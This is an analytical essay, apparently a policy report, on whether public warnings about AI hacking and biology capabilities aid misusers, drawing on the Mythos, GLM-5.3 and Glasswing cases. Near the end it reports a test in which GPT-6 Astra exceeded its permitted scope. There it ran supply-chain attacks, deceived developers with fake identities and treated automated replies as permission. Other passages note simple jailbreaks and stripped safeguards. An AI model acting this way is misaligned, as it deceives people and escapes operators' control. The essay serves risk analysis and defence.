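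Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, and the risk of a first attack on any given day after the report was higher. But the total volume of attacks did not change. According to a Temple University course summary of the study, the activity moved earlier in the life of the vulnerability, which made it more intense but also made it end sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) summarized the result similarly for a general audience in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, saying that full disclosure leads to attacks, but they stop earlier.

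The same number of attacks can do more harm if it reaches more organisations, because more of them then have a break-in to deal with. An early rush of attacks also hurts organisations that patch slowly the most. Moreover, flaws are not randomly assigned to the two groups. Researchers may publish immediately because a maker has ignored them or because a flaw seems too urgent to withhold, and either reason could itself affect the number of attacks.

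Software makers also behave differently when a flaw is public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from a vulnerability coordination centre and a public database to study how long companies took to release patches. At any given moment, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. This is probably the strongest finding in favour of publishing, though a patch protects only those who install it.

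These studies are old, and attackers have sped up since. The security firm VulnCheck identified 884 vulnerabilities for which evidence of attacks first appeared in 2025. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that attackers were using 28.96% of them on or before the day of official publication, up from 23.6% a year earlier. For those flaws, about 256 in all, the official listing came too late to have tipped off the first attackers, but it may not have been the first public notice. A VulnCheck researcher told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*) that some of the flaws had appeared in other public advisories before they got an official entry.

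Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's investigations of break-ins, estimates the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation begins on average a week before a patch is available. This may be compatible with VulnCheck's data, in which about 71% of exploited flaws saw their first known attack after publication, because the two firms measure from different events and see different victims. A minority of flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months can also make the average negative, and Bilge and Dumitras found secret attacks lasting up to two and a half years. Both firms sell protection against such attacks, so neither has much reason to play them down.

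VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers exploited only 1% of vulnerabilities in 2025. Officials and companies had published the rest too, but as far as anyone can tell, no criminal used them. Many of those flaws were minor or hard to use. Still, the low rate suggests that attackers are selective and that a lack of information is usually not what holds them back.

### A warning about strong heroin

A drug alert describes a product to the people who might buy it, unlike a software notice, which reveals weaknesses in other people's property to attackers. In 2011 health officials in British Columbia warned that unusually potent heroin was in circulation and that fatal overdoses were rising. The warning was meant to make people more careful.

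For *'It's more about the heroin'*, Kerr, Small and colleagues (2013) interviewed 18 people in Vancouver who were injecting heroin at the time. Nearly all of them knew about the warning, so it succeeded as public communication. This is some evidence that official notices also reach people one would rather not inform. Heroin users don't need to read a health department's website, because news about the quality of the supply matters to them and spreads.

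The warning did little to make drug users safer, and it had unintended effects that increased the danger of overdose. Research on similar alerts in Canada and Australia has in some cases found the same, with some people seeking out the stronger drug. Heroin is expensive and its quality varies, so a stronger batch is better value to someone with little money. Dealers' sales tactics, withdrawal, fixed habits and some users' belief that they wouldn't overdose also worked against the warning.

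A buyer like this is attracted by the same strength that makes the heroin dangerous. Officials can't easily leave the strength out of a warning, because it is the reason for the warning. Warnings about a capable AI model have the same problem.

Eighteen interviews can show that a reaction occurs and explain it, but not how common it is. The study did not count overdoses or compare Vancouver with a city that had no warning. It also included only people who were still injecting, so it would have missed anyone the warning had frightened off heroin altogether. Kerr and colleagues have a good case that the campaign backfired for some of its audience, but their method could not determine whether it caused more deaths than it prevented.

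### How much of this carries over to AI models

The software studies are the most rigorous, but they probably overstate how much a typical capability warning would help an attacker. A flaw notice identifies a specific weakness to attack. If there is a patch to compare with the original code, a skilled reader can often work out how to exploit the flaw, and automated attacks can then hit thousands of machines. The July notice about Kimi K3 named a tool but contained no method, so its reader still had to get the model running, find a victim and carry out the attack. There is no reason to expect a notice like that to increase attacks by five orders of magnitude.

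The software comparison also makes publishing warnings about AI models look better than it should. Full disclosure was tolerable in Mitra and Ransbotham's data because attacks ended sooner, probably thanks to patching. Developers can't patch an open-weight model that has already been downloaded. Potential victims can repair their own networks, which helps a lot, but a misuser can then use the model against another target. An early rush of misuse would therefore not necessarily mean less of it later.

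A warning about weak safeguards on a model that runs on its maker's computers resembles a software flaw notice much more closely, because it reports a flaw that the maker can fix without customers installing an update. The evidence that publicity makes software companies fix flaws faster seems to apply fairly directly to such warnings, as does the evidence that some attackers will try to exploit a flaw before it is fixed.

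The heroin study is the closest parallel to naming a model in a warning, because the heroin warning also pointed readers to a product they could obtain. However, those readers were already looking for heroin, so the study can't show that a warning turns anyone into a drug user, and it would be a stretch to conclude that a notice about Kimi K3 turns anyone into a hacker. The study is relevant to the narrower possibility that people who already want a model for hacking will take an official warning as a recommendation. They would find the warning easier to act on than Vancouver's heroin users did, because a model has a name and a download page, while a heroin buyer mostly has to trust the dealer about what is in the bag. Heroin users who ignored the warning were also risking their own lives. Fear for themselves might have restrained them, but it wouldn't restrain someone whose attack on a hospital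 endangers other people.

Al-Zawahiri's message concerned a whole class of weapons, and it followed years of speeches in which senior officials made them sound easy to make. A short technical notice that reports a model's failures along with its successes is a different sort of publicity, though a long series of notices, with headlines that omit the failures, might resemble those speeches more. The message is also a single document from one organisation, and groups that heard the same speeches and ignored them had no reason to write that down. But such documents rarely become public. Outsiders read this one only because a reporter who needed a computer after Kabul fell happened to buy the one that held it, so the lack of a second document is weak evidence that the message was unusual.

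## What followed public warnings about AI models

The effects of AI warnings can be studied directly, rather than by comparison with germ weapons or heroin, in the cases of two models released in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, were both the subject of public warnings. Putting the events in each case in date order makes it possible to ask what new information each one gave a potential misuser. In both cases, the developer's own launch revealed more than any other single event.

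### A model nobody could buy

News of Mythos leaked on 26 March 2026, twelve days before Anthropic announced it. On 7 April the company made the model official but withheld it from commercial release, offering it to selected organisations for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing, as Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, recounts. Anthropic's stated worry was misuse. Its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, call Mythos the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. (An exploit is a working attack on a software flaw.)

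The warning revealed to everyone at once that the model existed, who had it, and that its maker thought it too dangerous to sell. Someone did gain unauthorized access to the model, as would be expected if warnings attract people who would misuse one.

A small group of users of the chat service Discord gained access to the preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Landymore, who relays a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg published the story two weeks later, after the group had supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The Next Web describes the group's private channel as dedicated to gathering intelligence on unreleased AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group combined that access with information about Anthropic's usual practices from an earlier leak at a different firm. The group did not break through Anthropic's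 main defences.

I think the publicity was at most part of what drew the group, because its members looked for unreleased models as a hobby before anyone had warned about this one.

The group had also learned what to look for from the March leak. The announcement may still have helped by confirming that outside organisations now had the model, so there was something to find. The talk of danger may also have made getting access more prestigious. Because the warning and the launch came in the same announcement, we can't use the group's timing to separate their effects.

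Fortune relays that the group had used Mythos continuously and still had access in late April, but had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access reached its core systems or went beyond the contractor's environment. If both statements are right, the group was probably more interested in having the model than in doing harm with it. But both date from the first days after the story broke, and Fortune's account depends on what the group chose to show a reporter.

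A group with worse intentions could have got in through the same contractor. A warning about an unreleased model can therefore be of some use even to misusers who could never steal its weights, provided they have an insider. But the group that did get in relied on the contractor's access, and Anthropic would have had contractors whatever it said in public.

UK AISI's evaluation came after the break-in, so it can't have attracted these users. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute considered Mythos a step up over earlier leading models. Someone who wanted to misuse Mythos but had dismissed Anthropic's claims as boasting now had a reason to believe them, but still had no ordinary way to get the model.

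### Danger as a selling point

Many people dismissed the claims as boasting. Landymore writes that Anthropic "hyped" Mythos as too dangerous for the public. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) call the general habit of hyping AI as dangerous "criti-hype". They argue that talk of catastrophic AI attracts investors by making the technology look more powerful, and that it encourages regulation only large companies can meet.

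A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated. AISI, which sells nothing, found a real advance, and within five months a rival's model was getting similar results on one of the main tests. If developers do gain from saying their models are dangerous, they will keep saying it whether or not government institutes publish anything. Had AISI kept quiet about Mythos, Anthropic's claims would still have been public, but without AISI's independent check.

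Sellers on crime forums used this kind of advertising earlier. Hughes and colleagues describe a trade there in "Dark AI", chatbots promoted as free of safeguards. WormGPT is the best-known example. The press covered these products heavily, and security companies used them to market their own services. Forum members responded with many requests for free access and long, excited threads about the future of hacking, as we would expect if warnings act as advertising.

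Hughes and colleagues found hardly any discussion of whether the tools were useful, and no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with them. Users complained that the chatbots produced no usable code without an expert's guidance. The apparent developers of one product, which they soon withdrew, blamed the media for its reputation and admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Discussion of such products has fallen since early 2024.

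In this case, the publicity reached misusers, who believed it or at least hoped it was true. The argument failed at the fourth premise because the product gave them no real help. The case is less reassuring about better products, which might help them.

The Grok image generator is a less reassuring case. Hughes and colleagues say that it was explicitly promoted as allowing sexualised content with very few restrictions, and that in early 2026 people used it to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. The outcry included calls to ban X, the platform that offered it. In 2023, sellers on crime forums had been charging about a dollar for a single image of this kind, which suggests that making one took some skill or effort, whereas Grok required neither. Because Grok's image generator was made available and promoted at the same time, nobody can say how much of the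 abuse the promotion caused, but the case does show that a permissive model can be misused in this way when anyone can easily get and use it.

### GLM-5.3, date by date

The GLM-5.3 sequence is more useful than the Mythos one, because the public could eventually download the model.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it told a would-be misuser |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Press coverage of the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, the previous model | Z.ai's free models are good at this, and cheap |
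| 17 July | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 | An official estimate of how good |
| 14 August | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3, publishes its cyber scores and delays the weights | The name, the maker's own figures, and when to expect a download |
| About 28 August | Z.ai releases the weights | The model itself |
| Within days | Other people post modified versions with weakened safeguards | A version that refuses less |
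| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 | An independent ranking |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its report | Independent evidence of complete exploits, and of how weak the safeguards were |

By August, public reports had given anyone looking for a free hacking model good reason to wait for the next release from GLM-5.2's developer. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled leading American models on long tasks and cost about half as much to run. In July, UK AISI named it as one of two open-weight models that had narrowed the gap with closed ones. Saxe named the model in the title of *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, which a misuser could read as a recommendation.

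Z.ai then launched GLM-5.3, both warning about the model's hacking ability and advertising it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company called the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. The company also announced a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. On ExploitBench, the browser test from the Kimi K3 notice, KrASIA gives Z.ai's figure as 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's score of 32% had been public for three weeks, so on launch day a reader could tell from the three ExploitBench scores which open-weight model to choose for hacking.

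The company itself presented its model as a rival to Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to a few makers of closed models. That argument is reasonable, but in making it the company also told every reader that its new free model belongs in the same class as the one Anthropic had called too dangerous to sell.

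Accounts differ on how deliberately Z.ai developed the new skills. Axios reports that the company specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, while KrASIA reports that the company called the skills "emergent" and did not train the model as a dedicated cybersecurity model. Both could be true if the practice was part of a broader training programme, though "emergent" would then understate the role of that practice.

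Some of the model's popularity did not depend on its name. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had released the smaller Flash version anonymously as "Ox Alpha", and it quickly became popular on OpenRouter and other platforms before the company confirmed what it was.

### What the two reports added

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the model's weights were released, and Anthropic published its own nearly two weeks later. Modified versions of the model appeared before either report. The reports did add some information, but they can't have revealed to misusers that GLM-5.3 existed, that it was good at hacking or that someone had weakened its safeguards, because all of this was already public.

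At launch, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and checking flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations, KrASIA reports. Anthropic's tests made the model look stronger at exploitation than Z.ai had suggested. On ExploitBench, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), compared with 56 of 410 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference is small enough to be chance.

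A misuser would care more about how GLM-5.3 compares with other free models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that on an internal Anthropic benchmark of taking control of programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. For someone limited to open-weight models, GLM-5.3 therefore offers an ability that the other two did not show, though it seldom succeeded. This makes the fourth premise stronger for GLM-5.3 than it was for Kimi K3.

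Z.ai had also said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past these safeguards most of the time, but did not work against Anthropic's own protected models. This finding gave potential misusers a strong hint that they could get help, though those who had found one of the modified versions already knew that.

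The modified versions show that somebody already knew about the model's dangerous capabilities, but not that would-be misusers did. Tom's Hardware notes that people mostly make such versions for authorised attack simulations, although criminals can use them too. A hobbyist who posts one in the first week may have no connection to a criminal who hears about the model in the fifth.

Anthropic's report also gives more detail about method than the UK AISI and CAISI notice on Kimi K3 did, and some of it reached the press. That detail is the hardest part to defend, because it comes closest to a data hazard. The best defence is that the people who made the modified versions had evidently found their own method.

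Kumari reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, given public information about known flaws in Chrome, produced a working exploit for $20.40. It took eight hours of work by the model and 20 minutes of attention from Anthropic's researchers. They knew what to ask for and could recognise a good answer, so a beginner probably could not carry out an attack for the same amount.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, selling access to closed models while Z.ai gives its weights away. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company gains if governments come to see open weights as dangerous, but it gains less from telling customers that a free product nearly matches its own restricted one. Its main finding also has outside support. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber tasks. In October the security firm Irregular reported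 that the model had completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and had refused none of the offensive tasks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, which covers Irregular's report, also cites the American government's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems.

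The Tom's Hardware headline reads like marketing for Z.ai, but the article is more sceptical and says that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. As with Kimi K3, this probably means the reports could tip off few people who are able to run the model.

### Whether beginners could use what they found

Hughes and colleagues conducted the largest study of what criminals gain from AI models. The study used CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it by keyword and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Software sorted these by topic, two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 further discussions.

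Hughes and colleagues found a great deal of interest in AI models but little success in using them. The models mainly helped people who could already program, by replacing the web searches and cheat sheets they had used before. Beginners got little out of them, partly because most cybercrime relies on ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums, and copying one is easier than getting a chatbot to write a new one. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new vulnerability. The changes they did find were in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which criminals had already largely automated.

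Safeguards also worked better than the researchers, who are critics of the industry, seem to have expected. From late 2024, forum members complained that workarounds for the restrictions on leading models were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where a workaround keeps working, but found them slower, demanding to run and generally much worse.

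That last finding is the most likely to be out of date. The researchers later added data up to 10 July 2026, when GLM-5.2 had been out for only a few weeks and GLM-5.3 did not exist. In the first half of 2026, they saw criminals widely adopt Claude for ordinary programming, much as legitimate companies did. They also saw many complaints from newcomers who still couldn't produce anything useful, and more swindlers selling other forum members fake access to Claude.

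The forum posts are also relevant to the first premise. Members share advice on which companies' models are less strict, so at least the active ones have a source that does not depend on government notices. They also follow the news, since most of what they wrote about voice cloning and faked video in social engineering was about press reports, and little described anything they had done themselves. But discussion of Claude began to increase before the Mythos leak in March, along with the wave of programming use that started in January. Claude's usefulness seems a more likely cause of the increase than any warning.

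A second forum study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), reaches a similar result. It divides discussion of fraud on the forum Dread into six stages. AI comes up routinely in the stage where people talk about building up their capabilities. In the two stages where they carry out the fraud and take the money, it appears in only eight of more than 1,000 recorded events. The study concludes that its data only partly support the common view that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime.

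These studies cover only forums that are open to anyone, so they leave out closed gangs and states. They may also miss methods that work, since criminals have good reason not to describe them. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would normally produce a trade in tools and tutorials, which they did not find. That is a fair answer for ordinary cybercrime, but it is weaker for a small group that doesn't want to sell anything.

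Saxe thinks criminals' use of AI will change. He argues that no single task holds the criminal economy back, but that a capable model running privately could help with many tasks at once. He also argues that attackers could manage teams of AI agents that break into a network and spread through it with only occasional supervision. Both he and Hughes and colleagues could be right, because Hughes and colleagues describe what criminals had done by July 2026, while Saxe predicts what models at the level of GLM-5.2 and above will let them do.

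### Beginners in the laboratory

In February 2026, Hong and co-authors reported a biology trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

The trial measures uplift directly, but with groups of about equal size, its percentages represent only about four successes with AI help and five without. A simple calculation from those numbers gives a 95% interval for the effect of AI help of about nine percentage points worse to six points better. A dramatic effect is therefore unlikely, but AI help could still have nearly doubled the success rate.

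By contrast, AISI's own studies found that people without specialist training were several times more likely to write a workable laboratory protocol with an AI model than with the internet alone. The two results are less contradictory than they sound, because AI models produce text and so should help most with writing the protocol. Hong's volunteers also had to do the laboratory work, which is where al-Qaeda's programme failed as well. A novice drawn to a model by a warning may therefore get a better plan but still be unable to carry it out.

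We can conclude little from either finding about the models of late 2026, which are considerably stronger than those of mid-2025. The gap between plan and result may be narrowing, and by the time a trial has recruited, trained and supervised 153 people, better models will always be available.

### Data that could show cause

Neither sequence can show whether a warning caused misuse. If attacks with GLM-5.3 had risen in October, Z.ai's launch, the release of the weights, the modified versions, CAISI's assessment or Anthropic's report could have been responsible, since all of them fell within 46 days. Attackers were getting faster anyway. In April, Chmura predicted that exploitation of known but unpatched flaws would rise over the following months because of what the models could do, regardless of who wrote about them.

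The simplest improvement is a comparison. Researchers could count how often crime forums mention a model by name in the weeks before and after a warning, and do the same for a similar model that nobody warned about. The estimated effect is

(change for the model with the warning) − (change for the model without one).

In an invented example, weekly mentions of a model rise from 10 to 40 after a public warning about it, while mentions of a second model, which had no warning, rise from 10 to 30 over the same weeks. A before-and-after count would attribute 30 extra mentions to the warning, but comparing the two models attributes only 10 to it. The comparison works only if mentions of both models would have risen equally without the warning, and there is good reason to doubt that. Institutes tend to test the strongest new models, which would attract more attention from criminals even if the institutes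 said nothing.

Download counts are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because defenders, journalists and curious programmers read warnings too. A download of GLM-5.3 by a security team testing its own network counts the same as a download by a thief. A jump in downloads on 30 September would show that people had read Anthropic's report, but not whether they meant to misuse the model.

Companies that host open-weight models could collect better evidence, because they can see what people ask for. They could count new accounts that are soon used for plainly malicious requests, and check whether more of them appear in the days after a warning than at other times. Police could ask the offenders they arrest how they chose their tools. Even a few dozen answers would test the first two premises directly, although people who get caught may not be typical.

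The institutes could produce the most convincing evidence by publishing findings that aren't urgent on a random date within, say, four weeks of finishing their tests. Warnings would then coincide with new releases or bursts of press coverage only by chance, and the effects of these other causes would tend to cancel out over many models. This would take a long time, because only a handful of important models come out each year.

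## What defenders and the public gain, and when it outweighs the publicity

Showing that a warning prevented an attack is at least as hard as showing that it caused one, because an attack that never happens leaves no record. It is easier to ask what a warning enables or prompts well-meaning readers to do. The answer depends heavily on the danger. A company can install a software update within a week, and someone whose AI agent exceeds its instructions can restrict it the same day, but a new vaccine takes most of a year even when everything goes well.

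### Organisations with a network to protect

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cybersecurity agencies issued a joint warning on behalf of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), told boards and executives to expect AI to transform both attack and defence within months rather than years. It asked them to expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with old systems that no longer get updates, restrict who can reach critical systems, and rehearse the response to a break-in. *Frontier AI* (2026), which New Zealand's NCSC published four days earlier, gives guidance to the technical staff who would do the work.

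The agencies concede that none of these actions is new, and some organisations that have ignored the same advice for ten years will ignore it again. But a security manager who asks for money every year and doesn't get it can now show the board a statement from five governments that includes a deadline.

Test results can make that deadline more concrete. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Unlike the range in the Kimi K3 tests, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

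AISI listed many caveats. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching for intruders. The network was small and had no connection to the cloud services that most organisations use. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice alongside the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take offline any old system they can't scan, patch or monitor. He too said that only the urgency was new. But the urgency matters because most organisations are much slower than that. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found in October that exploited vulnerabilities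 typically take three months to patch.

Very little of this advice depends on which model did well in the test. The Five Eyes statement names no model or company, so a misuser can't use it to find a tool, but it gives a hospital nearly the same instructions as the December warning did. The model's name matters mostly to organisations that run the model themselves.

Out-Law News reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned financial firms, the day before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that the newest AI was "exposing existing cyber- and operational resilience weaknesses". Banks can probably do more with such a warning than most organizations, because they employ large security teams and their regulator may ask how they responded. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over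 a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. But the bank benefited from having the model, which a warning alone would not have given it.

### Project Glasswing, where finding outran fixing

The bank had access through Glasswing, the programme for selected defenders that Anthropic launched when it announced Mythos Preview. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, many of them in the partners' own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic's update does not include the number of the 10,000 vulnerabilities that the partners had fixed.

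Repair figures are available for a separate effort, in which Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read these projects' code, and volunteers maintain many of them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the company's May count of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November count.

| Open-source scan | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
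|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The columns are not quite comparable, because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicate reports before the November update (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The last two rows also don't show how many users have installed the patches.

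Critics find these results unimpressive. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a security firm that sells information about vulnerabilities, has tracked the project since April. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, just 15 of them added since September. The dashboard's count is higher, at 629, probably because the ledger identifies a flaw only after its disclosure period ends.

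Garrity also identified 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found, and could show that attackers had used only two of them. He takes this as a sign that the danger was oversold. But his firm had found that attackers exploited about 1% of all vulnerabilities in 2025. At that rate they would have used about four of the 442, and the difference between two and four could easily be chance. The vulnerabilities are also recent, and Anthropic reported them privately before publishing anything, so a low count is roughly what we would hope to see if the private reporting worked.

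His complaint about the burden on maintainers is harder to answer. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as minor. Anthropic acknowledged in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

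Organisations that own their code seem to do much better. Anthropic reports that business customers used one of its ordinary commercial models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and attributes the speed largely to their fixing their own software. A warning therefore does the most good when its readers have the authority and staff to make the repair. For an overworked volunteer, it may mainly add to the backlog.

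Not all of this benefit came from the public warning, because the partners would have found the same 10,000 flaws if Anthropic had given them the model and told nobody else. Anthropic says the project also prompted many other organisations to check their code with models already on sale. That would be a benefit of the publicity, but the company doesn't say how many organisations did so. The evidence so far from Glasswing shows that selected defenders can find many flaws with early access, and that everyone else's software is repaired slowly afterwards.

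### Biology, where defence is slow and few need the details

Most readers can't act on a warning that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. People can't patch their immune systems as they would software. Hospitals can stockpile masks and rehearse their procedures, but they can't prepare a treatment for a disease that nobody has identified.

Useful defences take a long time to build. One is DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each request against sequences from known dangerous organisms. Tightening it means agreeing on which sequences to flag, updating the software, and getting suppliers who don't screen to start. A misuser needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so all of them have to take part, which may require new laws in several countries.

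Vaccines take even longer. In January 2020 scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. In December, after a record eleven months, Britain authorised the first vaccine to have completed a large trial. Manufacturers then had to make billions of doses, and health services had to deliver them.

Few people or organizations need the details of a biological finding. They include the model's developer, DNA suppliers, some vaccine and drug researchers, and the health and security agencies of perhaps a few dozen countries. An institute could contact most of them directly. It couldn't do the same with a warning about network attacks, because nobody has contact details for every company with an unpatched server.

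Some findings matter to an even smaller group. In October AISI published a test of whether leading coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. Developers who restrict access to such tools most need the answer. If an agent can rebuild a tool from the scientific paper that describes it, restricting access to the original does much less good, and the developers would want to know this before they write their next paper.

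The general public still benefits from knowing that models are getting better at biology. Mandatory screening needs legislation and vaccine research needs public money, and politicians are unlikely to provide either if their voters have never heard of the problem. These defences take time to put in place, so the warning has to come early, but it can be brief and general. A legislator deciding whether to require screening doesn't need to know which pathogen the testers chose or which step of the work the model helped with.

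Keeping the details secret still has a drawback. In the botulinum case, withholding the sequence excluded the researchers who would have discovered that the alarm was exaggerated. The people who see a biological finding should therefore probably include some who have strong reasons to doubt it.

### Models that exceed their instructions

On 28 September 2026, AISI reported how GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated security tests when it could reach software outside the permitted scope. The concern was supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

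Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state plainly that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated targets elsewhere.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

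Someone who runs AI agents can use nearly all of this. The operator should make it technically impossible for an agent to reach anything outside the permitted systems, because instructions about scope are not enough. Requests for permission should go to a person and be denied automatically if nobody is available. Many companies may have set up automatic approval without thinking about it, since an agent that waits all night for an answer is a nuisance.

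AISI tested Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that look for this kind of activity, so ordinary customers should see less of it. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results. It could have been more reckless if it concluded that no real person would suffer, or more careful if it suspected a test. AISI says only that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

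AISI had already learned a similar lesson when agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which involved seven models and 122 runs. It disclosed the incident so that others could understand and deal with such behaviour before more capable models come into wide use, and later described changes to the security of its evaluations. If a government institute that specialises in dangerous models needed to tighten its containment, a software company new to using agents probably does too.

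After similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset (UKTN, 2026). He said that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough.

Misusers get much less from a report like this. They intend to order attacks themselves, so they don't need a model that attacks without permission, and one that picks its own targets could expose them. The report does confirm that Astra can complete a supply-chain attack with its filters removed. But OpenAI had already said at launch that the model could find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them, given the right tools and access, and the filters stay on for the public.

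### Holding developers to account

The Astra report also let outsiders compare OpenAI's account of the model with AISI's. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But in AISI's simulation, Astra completed an out-of-scope attack more than four times as often as Sol.

Both results could be true, because the tests differed. A model could follow its instructions better in most situations and worse in the one AISI built. But a customer who read only the company's overview would have been misled about how Astra behaves during security work. AISI published its result 25 days after the release, so early customers did not have it.

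A private report to OpenAI would have given the company the same chance to fix the problem, but it would not have let customers ask why the two accounts differ or legislators ask whether companies should keep evaluating their own models. This benefit doesn't depend on preventing attacks, and it is largely lost if the public never hears of the finding.

Developers' favourable claims need checking as well as their warnings. Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company had refused to release details of the vulnerabilities and was in effect asking for trust. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description, and releases the description later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the description hasn't changed. Until the descriptions come out, though,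 the hashes don't help readers judge whether the findings are any good.

### Who already knows, and whether a defence exists

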